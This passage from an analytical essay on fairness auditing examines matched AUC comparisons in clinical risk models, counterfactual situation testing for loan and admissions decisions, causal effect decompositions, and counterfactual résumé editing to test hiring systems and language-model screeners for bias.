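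*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* illustrates why an auditor might want both. The study matched people with Parkinson's disease to people without it, so the groups differed in health and not in social membership. In the resulting 28 pairs of similar age and sex, a classifier given only age had an AUC of 0.504, so age no longer predicted the disease, while the voice model had an AUC of 0.760. The voice model could still have learned to use vocal signs of age during training, which matching the test data cannot undo. A model retrained without the unbalanced data had an AUC of 0.798, which is better evidence that the voice itself carries information about the disease.

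### How much of the gap matching removed

| Test patients | AUC | 95% interval | Gap from Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.926 | 0.88 to 0.97 | |
| White, unmatched | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.066 |
| White, one per Black patient | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.94 | about 0.05 |
| White, two per Black patient | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.93 | about 0.04 |

Neither matched gap was statistically significant. The gap also narrowed when Ladhania and colleagues retrained the model. They conclude that differences in patient characteristics can explain much of the disparity. In the main analysis, though, matching removed less than half of the original gap (0.02 to 0.03 of 0.066).

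The loss of significance is weak evidence, because matching also discards most of the white patients. Judging by the second model's test data, the white test group probably shrank from about 5,000 people to fewer than 300 in the one-to-one comparison. The published intervals imply that the standard error of the gap rose from about 0.024 to 0.036. With that larger standard error, the comparison would probably have lost significance even if the gap had stayed at 0.066, which would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

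By the same rough calculation, the 95% interval for the one-to-one gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.12, which includes both zero and the original gap of 0.066. The comparison with two white patients per Black patient is more precise, and an unchanged gap would have remained significant in it. Its interval, from about −0.02 to 0.09, still includes both values. The data are therefore compatible with patient mix explaining all of the gap or none of it.

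To show that two AUCs are practically equal, an auditor should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. The interval here could have been narrower, since so many white patients were available. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) weight each person in the whole population in proportion to their propensity score for the group in question. The weighted population then has the same mix of covariates as the group, and the auditor compares the model's performance in the two. This method uses the same information as matching but doesn't discard most of the majority.

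### The second model

Ladhania and colleagues repeated the audit on a model that other researchers had developed from insurance claims. The model predicts new persistent opioid use among patients who had filled no opioid prescription between a year and a month before surgery. The Michigan records lacked some of its inputs, including reliable data on each patient's education, so the auditors used neighbourhood figures instead. They retrained the model on 8,759 of the 11,508 eligible patients and kept the rest for testing.

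The retrained model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.59 overall. The AUC was 0.59 for white patients and 0.71 for Black patients, but the difference of 0.121 was not significant (p = 0.075). Ladhania and colleagues report that this difference also narrowed after matching.

This gives the first result only limited support. The test data covered 2,749 patients. If Black patients were as common there as in the whole cohort, there were about 116 of them, and roughly 15 had the outcome. The interval for Black patients' AUC ran from 0.59 to 0.82. The patients also came from the same hospital system and cohort as before, so anything unusual about the Black patients in that cohort could have affected both models.

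### The exception for specificity

The AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital uses to separate high from low risk, so Ladhania and colleagues examined six further measures. The Michigan model looked better for Black patients on five of them, and matching reduced the difference. The sixth, specificity, was lower for Black patients. It is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

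They suggest that this reflects the higher rate of persistent use among Black patients, 26% against 20%, which raises their scores and puts more of them over a fixed threshold. A wider spread of risk could have the same effect even if the overall rates were equal. In the invented example, half of each group has the outcome. If a hospital flags only the patients with a 90% risk, sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) is 72% in the group of interest and 18% in the comparison group. Specificity is 92% in the group of interest and 98% in the comparison group.

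Specificity may matter more than ranking for these patients. A false alarm could lead a surgeon to withhold pain relief from someone who needed it, and Ladhania and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients already have worse access to opioids.

The AUC can also miss systematic errors in the size of predicted risks. A model that halved every Black patient's predicted risk would still rank Black patients in the same order, so their AUC would not change, but it would flag far fewer of them for help. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) therefore treats calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, as a separate property that auditors need to check within each group.

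### What an explained gap leaves open

If a larger study found that matching removed the gap completely, that would reveal little about the quality of the model, as Pfohl and colleagues explain. If race is not an input, patients with the same covariates get the same score. If they also have the same chance of the outcome regardless of race, the model will be equally accurate for matched Black and white patients, even if it is a bad model. For example, a model that made poor predictions for patients with severe pain would fail more often in a group with more severe pain. But it would fail equally often for the matched white patients, so the audit would show no gap.

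The comparison is more useful as a test of whether race still predicts the outcome once the covariates are known. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on American census data. Covariates explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, but generally not for one predicting who has public health insurance. In Michigan, if the remaining gap of 0.04 or 0.05 is real and the matches are good, Black and white patients with similar records differ in how often they develop persistent opioid use, or at least in how often the records show it.

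Ladhania and colleagues go further and treat a gap that narrows as a possible sign of upstream bias, meaning faults that enter the data before anyone trains a model, such as unequal care or inconsistent measurement. Some of the covariates could well have such faults. If doctors had undertreated some Black patients' pain for years, those patients would report more pain before surgery, the group's risks would vary more and its AUC would rise. Matching on pain would then explain the gap, but the unequal care would remain. The covariates can also differ for other reasons, such as age or which patients a university hospital attracts, and researchers cannot distinguish these from unequal care using a matched AUC.

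The outcome is also flawed, because it records filled prescriptions rather than need or misuse. A patient in pain who cannot get a prescription, or cannot afford to fill one, counts as having no persistent use. Past prescribing also strongly predicts the outcome. In the published counts, 6% of patients without recent opioid prescriptions went on to persistent use, compared with 34% of patients with them. The model may therefore be partly predicting how doctors prescribe. If poverty stops equal shares of Black and white patients from filling prescriptions, matching will not reveal the error. A gap may remain after matching if doctors treat similar patients differently by race after surgery, so a remaining gap can also be a sign of upstream bias.

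Ladhania and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are consistent with upstream influences but do not prove them. They also say they cannot rule out unrecorded factors, mislabelled outcomes or measurement that differs by race. Their main indicator of disadvantage describes neighbourhoods, not individuals, and all the patients came from one large academic centre.

### A kidney model and two groups of women

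Ladhania and colleagues cite a study of sex differences in predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, as a case where matching did not reduce a gap. The study used a different design from theirs, matching women to other women. Cao and colleagues published it in 2022, and Cao (2024) describes it in full in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*.

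The researchers trained a model on patients at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, 94% of whom were men. For severe kidney injury, its AUC there was 0.71 for women and 0.84 for men. After extra training on Michigan patients, half of them women, the AUC was 0.86 for Michigan women but 0.69 for women at the veterans' hospitals. To test whether differences between the patients explained this gap, the researchers selected 3,119 Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The AUC for this matched group was still 0.86. Cao considers differences in medical practice a more likely explanation than differences between patients.

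The matching was too coarse to settle the question. Security rules kept the two sets of records apart, so the researchers could match only on four summary figures, while the model used 1,467 predictors. They matched average age but not the spread of ages, and a wider spread tends to raise an AUC. The standard deviation was 18.4 years among the matched Michigan women and 14.6 among the women veterans.

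The estimate for women veterans also relies on very few cases. The model made a new prediction every six hours, and severe injury followed only 88 of the 41,443 predictions for women in the test data. Those 88 probably came from about 20 women. The published interval of 0.63 to 0.75 is too narrow because it was calculated as if the predictions were independent. Because nobody matched women to men, the study cannot show how matching would have affected the gap between the sexes.

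### Reporting a matched AUC beside the raw one

Since 2024, a US federal rule has required health organisations that use AI to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Comparing AUCs across groups is a common way to check for it. Ladhania and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports AUCs by group add a matched analysis. Recent evaluations of clinical models vary in how close they come to doing this.

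*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a C-statistic, a measure closely related to the AUC, of 0.712 for Black patients and 0.689 for white patients. The paper also reports that predicted risks agreed with observed risks on average in both groups, and concludes that the model performed equitably. The calibration check is valuable, but without matching, it is unclear whether the similar C-statistics reflect equal accuracy for similar patients or differences in patient mix that happened to cancel out.

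*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUC gap as its main measure of fairness, partly because the AUC needs no threshold and the rate of disease may differ between groups. The AUC stays the same if two groups differ only in how common the disease is, but it is higher for a group whose cases are easier to tell from its healthy patients, as they would be if that group's disease were more advanced.

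Some researchers adjust by regression instead of matching. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model for detecting suspicious areas in mammograms. The AUC was 0.976 for Black patients and 0.972 for white patients. After adjustment for age and breast density, race did not significantly predict false alarms, but density did, and the risk was 2.5 times as high in the densest breasts as in the reference category. The finding gives developers a reason to focus on images of dense tissue, but a group in which dense breasts are common would still get more false alarms.

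*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) is closer to a matched audit. It compares race and sex groups within the same hospital, type of X-ray view and age band, which amounts to exact matching on a few broad categories. It examines how well the models ranked patients separately from the errors made with one threshold for everyone, and traces the group differences to the shared threshold. An audit that reported only AUCs, which measure only ranking, would have missed the problem. A hospital can change a threshold without retraining the model.

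## Loan applicants: whether a comparator should have the same income

In the opioid audit, matching patients on their pain would have hidden any unequal treatment that caused the pain. Matching loan applicants on income raises the same problem. A bank has good reason to refuse a loan to someone who earns too little, but an applicant may earn too little because employers discriminated. An auditor can compare a rejected woman with men who earn what she earns, or with men who earn what she would have earned as a man, and may reach different conclusions about the same decision.

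### Situation testing by nearest neighbours

Situation testing began as a way to gather evidence for discrimination cases. Investigators recruit people who are alike except for race or sex, have them apply for the same job or flat, and compare the replies. In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) replaced the testers with past applicants. For each member of the group of interest, their method searches the records for the most similar applicants inside and outside the group and compares how the decision maker treated the two sets. They also proposed correcting decisions that look discriminatory before training a new model on the records.

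The similarity measure averages the differences over all covariates. For a number such as salary, the difference is the absolute gap between two people divided by the range of salaries in the data. For a category, it is 0 if the two people agree and 1 if they don't. The auditor takes the k nearest people in each group and calculates

Δ = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is the share rejected among the complainant's k neighbours in her own group and p₀ the share rejected among her k neighbours outside it. A positive Δ marks a potential case of discrimination. It counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if

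Δ − 1.645 √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / k )

is above zero.

The method matches on the covariates themselves because matching on a propensity score balances groups but doesn't necessarily make the two people in each pair similar. Each complainant needs several comparators, since an odd decision about one comparator would prove little and courts often want evidence that rules out chance.

The auditor still has to choose the covariates. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses a causal diagram to select the variables that directly affect the decision. For an algorithm, those variables are its inputs, so the test can detect only direct use of group membership.

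### The woman on $35,000

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, changed how the method picks outsiders. They first estimate what the complainant's covariates would have been had she belonged to the other group, then look for outsiders near that estimated profile. Her neighbours in her own group stay the same. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) extended the experiments in a longer article with the same main title.

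Their example is a simulated bank that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × balance > $225,000.

The bank never uses gender, but the simulation makes women poorer. It lowers a woman's salary by $1,500 times a random number that averages 10, for an average loss of $15,000. It also lowers her balance by $300 times a random number that averages 4, for an average loss of $1,200. Everyone's balance includes 30 cents for each dollar of salary, so her lower salary reduces her balance by another $4,500 on average, for a total of $5,700.

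A bank rejects a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. Alvarez and Ruggieri model her male counterpart by keeping the part of her finances that gender doesn't explain and recalculating the rest as if she were a man. This gives him a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. (They print her balance as $7,948 elsewhere, which fits the equations better.) Plain situation testing would compare women like her with men who earn about $35,000, to test whether the bank treats men and women with the same finances alike. The counterfactual version would compare the same women with men who earn about $51,000, to test whether she would have got the loan if being a woman had not reduced her finances.

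Both comparisons should give the same answer here. The bank's formula gives the woman $70,240 and her modelled counterpart $120,056, both far below $225,000. Men near either profile would also be rejected, so she has no case.

The methods give different results closer to the cut-off. Suppose a woman has a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $25,000. Her total is $205,000, so the bank rejects her, as it does men with the same finances. If her counterpart has $15,796 more in salary and $5,904 more in balance, as in the published example with the higher balance, his total is $250,316 and he gets the loan. Plain situation testing finds no discrimination, whereas the counterfactual version reports a potential case.

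The two questions roughly match two kinds of claim in European law. Direct discrimination means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, and a defendant cannot in principle justify it. Indirect discrimination means disadvantaging a protected group through an apparently neutral rule, which a defendant may justify by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for indirect discrimination. If the method gives a positive result, the bank only has to answer the claim, and it might successfully argue that it needs to know what borrowers earn.

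### How many cases each method found

The simulated data contain 5,000 loan applicants, including 1,712 women. Alvarez and Ruggieri also used real grades and test scores from 21,790 American law school applicants, but they invented the admission rule. The rule admits the 505 applicants for whom 0.6 times the college grade average plus 0.4 times the admission test score exceeds 20.8. The table gives the number of potential cases by the number of neighbours in each group.

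| Group of interest | Method | k = 15 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, simulated loans | Plain | 55 | 65 | 84 | 107 | 204 |
| | Counterfactual | 288 | 313 | 342 | 395 | 534 |
| Non-white applicants, law school | Plain | 33 | 51 | 61 | 64 | 78 |
| | Counterfactual | 256 | 309 | 337 | 400 | 503 |
| Women, law school | Plain | 77 | 101 | 229 | 258 | 484 |
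| | Counterfactual | 78 | 120 | 253 | 296 | 493 |

The counterfactual method finds about five times as many cases as the plain method among the simulated women at k = 15, and almost eight times as many among non-white law school applicants. The counts are nearly equal for women applying to law school. In *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024), which uses the same law school data, the plain method finds slightly more cases for women at k = 25 (117 against 106).

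The size of the adjustment explains most of this pattern. In the law school model, a non-white applicant's white counterpart has 0.22 more grade points and 4.64 more test points, which raises the admission total by 1.99. A woman's male counterpart has 0.61 more test points but 0.13 fewer grade points, which raises the total by only 0.17. Few women are close enough to the threshold for that to change the decision. The counterfactual method mainly counts people who fall short by less than the adjustment, so a larger assumed adjustment produces more cases.

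The plain method's 55 cases among the loan applicants need a different explanation, probably inexact matching, because the bank ignored gender and exact matching would have found none. Among the cases that both methods found at k = 15, the complainants' female neighbours average $224,837 on the bank's formula and their male neighbours $227,919. That difference of about $3,100 is enough to put the men on the other side of the cut-off. The plain method also found 45 women whom the bank seemed to favour, as one would expect if the errors in matching went in both directions.

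Testing for statistical significance did not prevent these errors. At k = 15, 44 of the 55 disfavoured women and 41 of the 45 favoured ones passed the test. The formula treats each decision as a random draw, although the bank applied a fixed rule, and does not separate a real difference in treatment from a difference in finances. It is also unreliable when rejection rates are close to 0% or 100%. For one complainant, all the women and none of the men had been rejected, so the formula gave an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which wrongly implies that a few dozen decisions left no uncertainty.

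The number of cases also depends on k for reasons that have little to do with discrimination. With 250 neighbours, each complainant's female group includes 15% of all the women in the loan data, and her male group includes 8% of the men. Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that Δ approaches the raw gap between the groups as k grows. The auditor also faces the problem of reused comparators again. Even at k = 15, the average man in the data is a neighbour to about eight women, so the cases are not separate pieces of evidence.

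### Approved women and women in two groups

Alvarez and Ruggieri compare their method with counterfactual fairness, a criterion that a model meets if it gives a person and her modelled counterpart the same decision. By this criterion, the bank treated 376 women unfairly, because it rejected them but would have approved their counterparts. When they added each woman and her counterpart to the two groups of neighbours, their method identified all 376 at k = 15, along with 44 others.

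They present the additional cases as evidence that a counterfactually fair model can still discriminate. But for these 44 women, the average member of the female group scored about $227,300 on the bank's formula, just above the cut-off, so the typical complainant had apparently got her loan. The method counts her as a case because the bank rejected some of her female neighbours, who were slightly poorer, but none of the men near her richer counterpart. This result may indicate a problem with how the bank treats women near the cut-off, but it is an odd basis for an individual complaint.

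The law school data also allowed a test of claims based on two characteristics at once. A non-white woman could claim that she suffered discrimination both as a woman and, separately, as a non-white applicant, or that she suffered it specifically as a non-white woman. European law recognises only the first kind of claim. At k = 15, the counterfactual method found 8 cases of the first kind and 130 of the second. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that the law misses discrimination at the intersection of race and gender.

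The figures support a narrower conclusion. Among the women who had a case only at the intersection of race and gender, the test for race alone compared an average rejection rate of 93% with one of 23%, and the test for gender alone compared 96% with 94%. Most of these women could probably have brought a claim based on race. They failed the recognised test because it also required a gap for gender, and the model's adjustment for gender was tiny. The experiment shows that requiring two separate gaps is a demanding standard, but it doesn't identify a disadvantage that affects non-white women but not non-white men.

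### Direct and total effects

A mediator such as salary lets one define several effects of group membership. Write M(1) for the finances an applicant would have as a woman and M(0) for those she would have as a man. Let Y(a, m) be the decision if her gender is a and her finances are m. For a woman, the total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which splits into two parts:

{ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) } + { Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) }.

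The first part is a direct effect, in which her gender changes and her finances stay the same. Plain situation testing is meant to estimate this effect. The second part is an indirect effect, in which her gender is male throughout and only her finances change. Counterfactual situation testing is meant to estimate the sum of the two effects.

For the invented applicant on $80,000, with approval counted as 1, the direct effect is 0 − 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 − 1 = −1. The effect is also entirely indirect across the simulation as a whole. The bank rejected 60.9% of women and would have rejected 38.7% of them with their modelled finances, so the total effect is about 22 percentage points.

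The bank rejected 39.2% of men, so the raw gap is also about 22 points. The two figures agree because the simulation assigns gender at random, and the causal model accordingly assumes that nothing influences both gender and finances. Under that assumption, the two groups would have had the same finances on average if not for gender, so the whole raw gap is an effect of gender. For estimating the average effect, the causal model adds almost nothing to a simple comparison of rejection rates, but it also divides the gap among individual women.

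An auditor can also separate the indirect effect by route. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hiring system in which gender affects both education and hobbies, and both affect who gets the job. An expert might accept a gap due to education, as an explaining variable, but reject a gap due to hobbies, which serve as a proxy for gender. A path-specific effect includes only the effect through routes the expert considers unfair.

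Another of their examples shows how easy it is to confuse the terms. Twelve women and twelve men apply for jobs, and five of each are hired. Eight of the women but only four of the men want jobs with flexible hours, which are harder to get. Women and men are hired at the same rate for flexible jobs, but for the other jobs 75% of women are hired and only 50% of men. Makhlouf and colleagues calculate an average advantage for women of 12.5 percentage points and call it the total effect. But their calculation keeps each person's type of job fixed. If family duties steer women towards flexible jobs, as their account suggests, the type of job is a mediator and the 12.5 points are a direct effect. The total effect would then be zero, because women's advantage in the other jobs is cancelled by their applying more often for jobs that are harder to get.

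### Omitted and included variables

In regression terms, let S be the lender's score and M a single covariate:

S = α + τA + βM + error.

If the average M differs between the groups by δ, an audit that ignores M finds a gap of τ + βδ, and an audit that matches on M finds τ. When τ is the target, βδ is omitted-variable bias. If M is an illegitimate criterion, or a disadvantage that the audit is supposed to count, the target is τ + βδ. Matching on M then causes the opposite error, −βδ, which is the included-variable bias that Jung and colleagues described.

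The simulated bank illustrates this with its own numbers. The gaps below follow from the equations of the simulation.

| Covariates the auditor matches on | Average gap in salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|
| None | −$43,500 |
| Salary | −$6,000 |
| Salary and balance | 0 |

In the second row, women have $1,200 less in the bank than men on the same salary. The formula multiplies this gap by 5, so τ is −$6,000 when M is salary. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points, one directly and 1.5 through the balance, so β = 2.5. δ is −$15,000. Leaving out salary therefore gives −6,000 + 2.5 × (−15,000) = −43,500.

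An auditor who matches on nothing blames the bank for wages that employers set, while one who matches on salary and balance overlooks that the bank's rule refuses loans to people because their wages are low. No statistical test can select the right row, because all three use the same data and the choice depends on what the lender should be held responsible for. Reporting all three at least lets readers choose, and shows them that most of the disadvantage comes through salary.

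### When equal incomes make people less comparable

Whether conditional independence holds for this bank depends on what it would mean for a female applicant to have been a man. If it means only that the bank would see a man's name on the same application, the assumption holds, because the bank ignores names.

Now suppose Y(0) is the decision an applicant would have received after living as a man. Consider a man and a woman who each total $205,000 on the bank's formula. His Y(0) is a rejection, because he is already a man. Hers is usually an approval, because her male counterpart is about $43,500 better off on average. Y(0) therefore depends on group membership among people with identical finances, and the assumption fails. Matching on income caused the failure. Gender was random in this simulation, so the assumption would have held without matching.

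Alvarez and Ruggieri express a similar idea in terms of effort. They argue that if a woman has to overcome more than a man to earn $35,000, it is fair to compare her with other women on that salary but unfair to compare her with men on it. This is a moral view that one may accept or reject, but the argument also has a statistical version, which matters when the auditor compares a lender's errors instead of its decisions.

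Suppose diligence raises both salaries and the chance of repaying a loan, and nobody records it. A woman who earns as much as a man despite lower pay for women will tend to be more diligent than he is, and so a safer borrower. A bank that gives them the same score then overestimates her risk. The audit would find a gap in errors, but part of it would reflect the unrecorded diligence, not the bank's response to her gender. Matching on more covariates can increase this kind of bias if both group membership and an unrecorded trait affect those covariates.

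### Whether membership of a group can be a cause

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to speak of the same person with a different race or sex. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could in principle have been different for the same person. A drug qualifies because a patient could have received another one, but Holland considered race and sex attributes of people rather than treatments. On this view, the question of what a woman would have earned as a man has no clear answer, however good the data are.

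The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a different objection, which Alvarez and Ruggieri quote and discuss. She argues that race is a social category that shapes people's opportunities and the meaning others attach to their characteristics. Imagining a white man with exactly the same history as a particular Black man therefore reduces race to little more than skin colour, and a test that compares such a pair rests on a misunderstanding of both what race is and why discrimination is wrong. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later extended the argument to sex and to causal diagrams. They argue that many features shown in a diagram as effects of sex are part of what it means to belong to that sex in a given society. An arrow from sex to those features would then misrepresent the relation, because one could not change the sex while leaving the rest of the diagram's structure intact.

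Alvarez and Ruggieri accept much of the criticism of identical comparators and propose the modelled profile in response. In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, a mother, because she has published only 12 papers. Comparing her with Mike, who was also denied tenure with 12 papers, would defeat her claim. If motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, the relevant comparator is Vincent, who got tenure with 18. This answers the complaint that tests ignore how gender shapes a career. It is a weaker answer to Holland and to the argument about diagrams, because the auditor still has to calculate what Clara would have published as a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri respond that the law already requires comparisons of this kind and that Kohler-Hausmann offers no other way to test for discrimination.

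James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose another reply, which Gaebler and colleagues follow. They treat the decision maker's perception of a person's group as the cause. It is easy to imagine a loan officer reading the same file with a different name on it, and the auditor need not ask what the applicant's life would have been like. However, this approach is of little use for the simulated bank. A formula that ignores gender involves no perception of gender that could be changed, so the auditor knows the effect is zero before collecting any data.

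Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, change the applicant's credit score and leave gender alone. They ask how high the score would have to be for a woman to reach a given chance of approval, and whether similar men need a lower one. For a chosen probability γ, the required score is

Ψ(γ) = the smallest t for which E[Y(t)] ≥ γ,

where Y(t) is the decision at credit score t. The auditor estimates Ψ separately for similar women and similar men, for example with propensity-score weights, and compares the two. Since people can raise their credit scores, Holland's objection doesn't apply to t. The simulated bank would pass a test of this kind. With a salary of $35,000, a man and a woman both need a balance above $38,000. The test disregards how much harder it may be for her to save that amount, which is the effort that concerns Alvarez and Ruggieri.

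An auditor can also drop the causal claim and use the matched gap only to describe how much more often the lender rejected women than men with similar recorded finances. The auditor then doesn't have to ask what would have happened if an applicant had been of a different sex. This description may be enough to prompt an investigation, and it can establish that the lender's stated criteria don't account for the gap. But it can't show that the lender rejected women because of their sex, and the auditor still has to decide which finances to match on.

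### The price of a modelled profile

Counterfactual situation testing can't be read descriptively, because the man on $50,796 does not appear in any records. His finances come from a causal model, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that model. Alvarez and Ruggieri say there is no true model to check it against. They want experts and the people affected to agree on one, and acknowledge that several models may fit the same data. Agreement may be possible in a policy review, but in a lawsuit the bank has a strong reason to dispute a model that creates richer comparators for the complainant.

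An adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for the person making a claim, even in the simulation, where the researchers wrote the equations themselves. Men's salaries there are multiples of $10,000, and the penalties for women are multiples of $1,500. A woman on $35,000 therefore almost certainly lost $15,000 from a potential $50,000, so the modelled $50,796 is close. The adjustment of $15,796 looks like an estimate of the average loss, applied to everyone. Actual losses have a standard deviation of about $4,700, so for many other women the error would be several thousand dollars.

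A larger problem with the law school model is that it attributes the entire average difference in test scores between white and non-white applicants to race. It adds the same 4.64 points to every non-white applicant's score, whatever their school, family income or ethnic group. The highest possible score is 48, so anyone who scored above 43.4 gets a counterpart with an impossible score, and the nearest real white applicants are those with the best scores. The case counts do not show this lack of overlap.

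The model also largely determines the direction of the findings. In the loan data, the counterfactual method found no women favoured by the bank at any value of k, because the model makes each woman's male counterpart richer than she is. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that testing for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They reply that the test does not always find discrimination, since the result also depends on how much weight the decision maker gives the affected covariates.

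An auditor can at least calculate how far a claim depends on the model. The invented applicant on $80,000 falls $20,000 short of the cut-off, and her modelled counterpart gains $45,316 under the bank's formula. The counterpart therefore gets the loan as long as gender accounts for more than 44% of that adjustment. A judge who doubts the model's figures may still be willing to decide whether the true share is above 44%. The counterpart of the woman on $35,000 would be approved only if the adjustment were more than three times as large as the model's.

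## Hiring systems: when the auditor can edit the application instead

Matching works from decisions that a system has already made. An auditor who can submit applications to the system has a more direct option, which is to change the applicant's name or sex, resubmit the application and compare the two outputs. If the system computes a score f from a group signal a and the rest of the application z, the effect of the signal on that applicant is

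f(1, z) − f(0, z).

An auditor who can edit an application sees the system's output for both versions, so they don't need to estimate one of them from a similar applicant. An exactly matched pair estimates the same difference when the group signal is among the system's inputs, but it requires two real people who match on everything else. Editing works for any applicant, including those with no match in the other group.

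### From fictitious applicants to repeated queries

Editing applications to test for bias comes from audit studies of human decision makers. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equivalent except for a signal such as a name, assign the signal at random, and compare how often employers reply. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the design influential in 2004. Employers in their study called back applicants with distinctively white names more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. Random assignment makes the two sets of applications alike on average in every other respect, recorded or not, whereas matching can only balance what the auditor has recorded.

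An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under several names, so auditors send each employer only a few applications. The results are therefore more informative about employers in general than about any one of them. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) developed statistical methods for drawing conclusions about individual jobs. In one experiment, some employers contacted both of two white applicants for a job and neither of two Black applicants. Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of these jobs involved illegal discrimination.

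An auditor can query an algorithm thousands of times. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave language models 24,024 pairs of Black and white candidates for 6,006 real job postings. If the output varies between runs, as a language model's can, the auditor has to repeat each query and average the results.

### Resetting sex, race and age one decision at a time

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposed such an audit for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to score and filter applicants. Barach had no access to a commercial system, so the paper uses a logistic regression instead. The regression predicts whether someone in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000, using education, weekly hours, type of employer, sex, race and whether the person is over 40. A high enough prediction counts as advancing to the next stage.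 The audit resets sex, race and age to the favoured group's values, scores the record again, and flags the decision if it changes.

Among 14,653 test records, 12.8% advanced, and women advanced at only 7.8% of the rate for men. Resetting the three attributes changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% of decisions changed from rejection to acceptance, so about 7.1% must have changed from acceptance to rejection. That is more than half of everyone who advanced. It doesn't fit the stated design, because giving people the favoured group's attributes should rarely cause a rejection. Men's scores also fell by an average of 7.5 points after the reset, although it leaves a man's sex unchanged. Age probably explains both results. Barach treats people over 40 as the disadvantaged group, but they tend to earn more than younger people, so resetting an older man's age would lower his predicted income.

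Barach reports that the size of the shift in score predicts which decisions change with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. But the auditor has to rescore every record to calculate the shift, and that already shows which decisions change. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people who were rejected because of their attributes. Reviewing only the 0.9% of decisions that changed from rejection to acceptance would have found all of them.

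The audit's results on proxies are more useful. When Barach replaced each flagged decision with its edited version, the ratio of women's advance rate to men's rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to detect adverse impact. Part of the gap remained because education and working hours, which the edit left unchanged, also differ between the groups. Most of the changed decisions went from acceptance to rejection, so the correction would have cut the share of people who advanced to about 6.6%.

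### Résumés written by language models

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, also published in August, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) edited whole résumés. Six of the seven researchers work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, which has a commercial interest in such tests and has not published the code or the résumés. The researchers present the results as an illustration of the method, not an audit of a deployed product.

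Language models wrote résumés that left out the candidate's identity, then rewrote each one in nine versions with signals of sex, origin, age, distance from work, languages or disability. Another language model summarised every résumé under headings such as role, skills and education. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings, then scored how closely each summary fitted the job description. The test covered five jobs with 100 candidates each.

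The team compared scores and ranks using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired data and doesn't assume a normal distribution. They used McNemar's test for changes to the ten-person shortlist, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Applying nine measures to ten versions, including the neutral one, gave 90 results. Of these, 86 passed the preset limits, four fell into a band marked for investigation and none failed. Average scores rose by between 0.0013 and 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. After correction, the increase was statistically significant only for the version describing older women with a disability. Candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in the ranking.

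These results are less reassuring than they look because Yashwant and colleagues ranked each version only against other résumés of the same version. If the system had taken the same number of points from every older woman with a disability, their order would not have changed, and neither would eight of the nine measures, which depend only on rank. Each version also filled exactly ten places out of 100, so the selection rates that the four-fifths rule compares could not differ between groups. The study's "impact ratio" instead measures the share of shortlisted candidates who stayed on the list, which was between 84% and 92%.

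A uniform penalty could show up only in the average score. The summaries may also have removed most of the information about group membership before scoring, since none of their headings covers name, age or disability. Each version changes two to four characteristics at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Some versions add fluency in English, which an employer might reasonably value.

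Rewriting a résumé can also change how qualified the candidate seems. The team proposes checking for this by measuring how far a version's score moves from the neutral résumé's score, but they use the same difference to measure bias. A better control would be to rewrite the résumé without changing any group signal. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that such rewrites reversed 4.0% and 5.2% of decisions by two simple keyword methods, and considerably more by language models. In the ManpowerGroup study, between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved on or off the shortlist, and rewording alone could explain this.

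### What an edited name leaves in place

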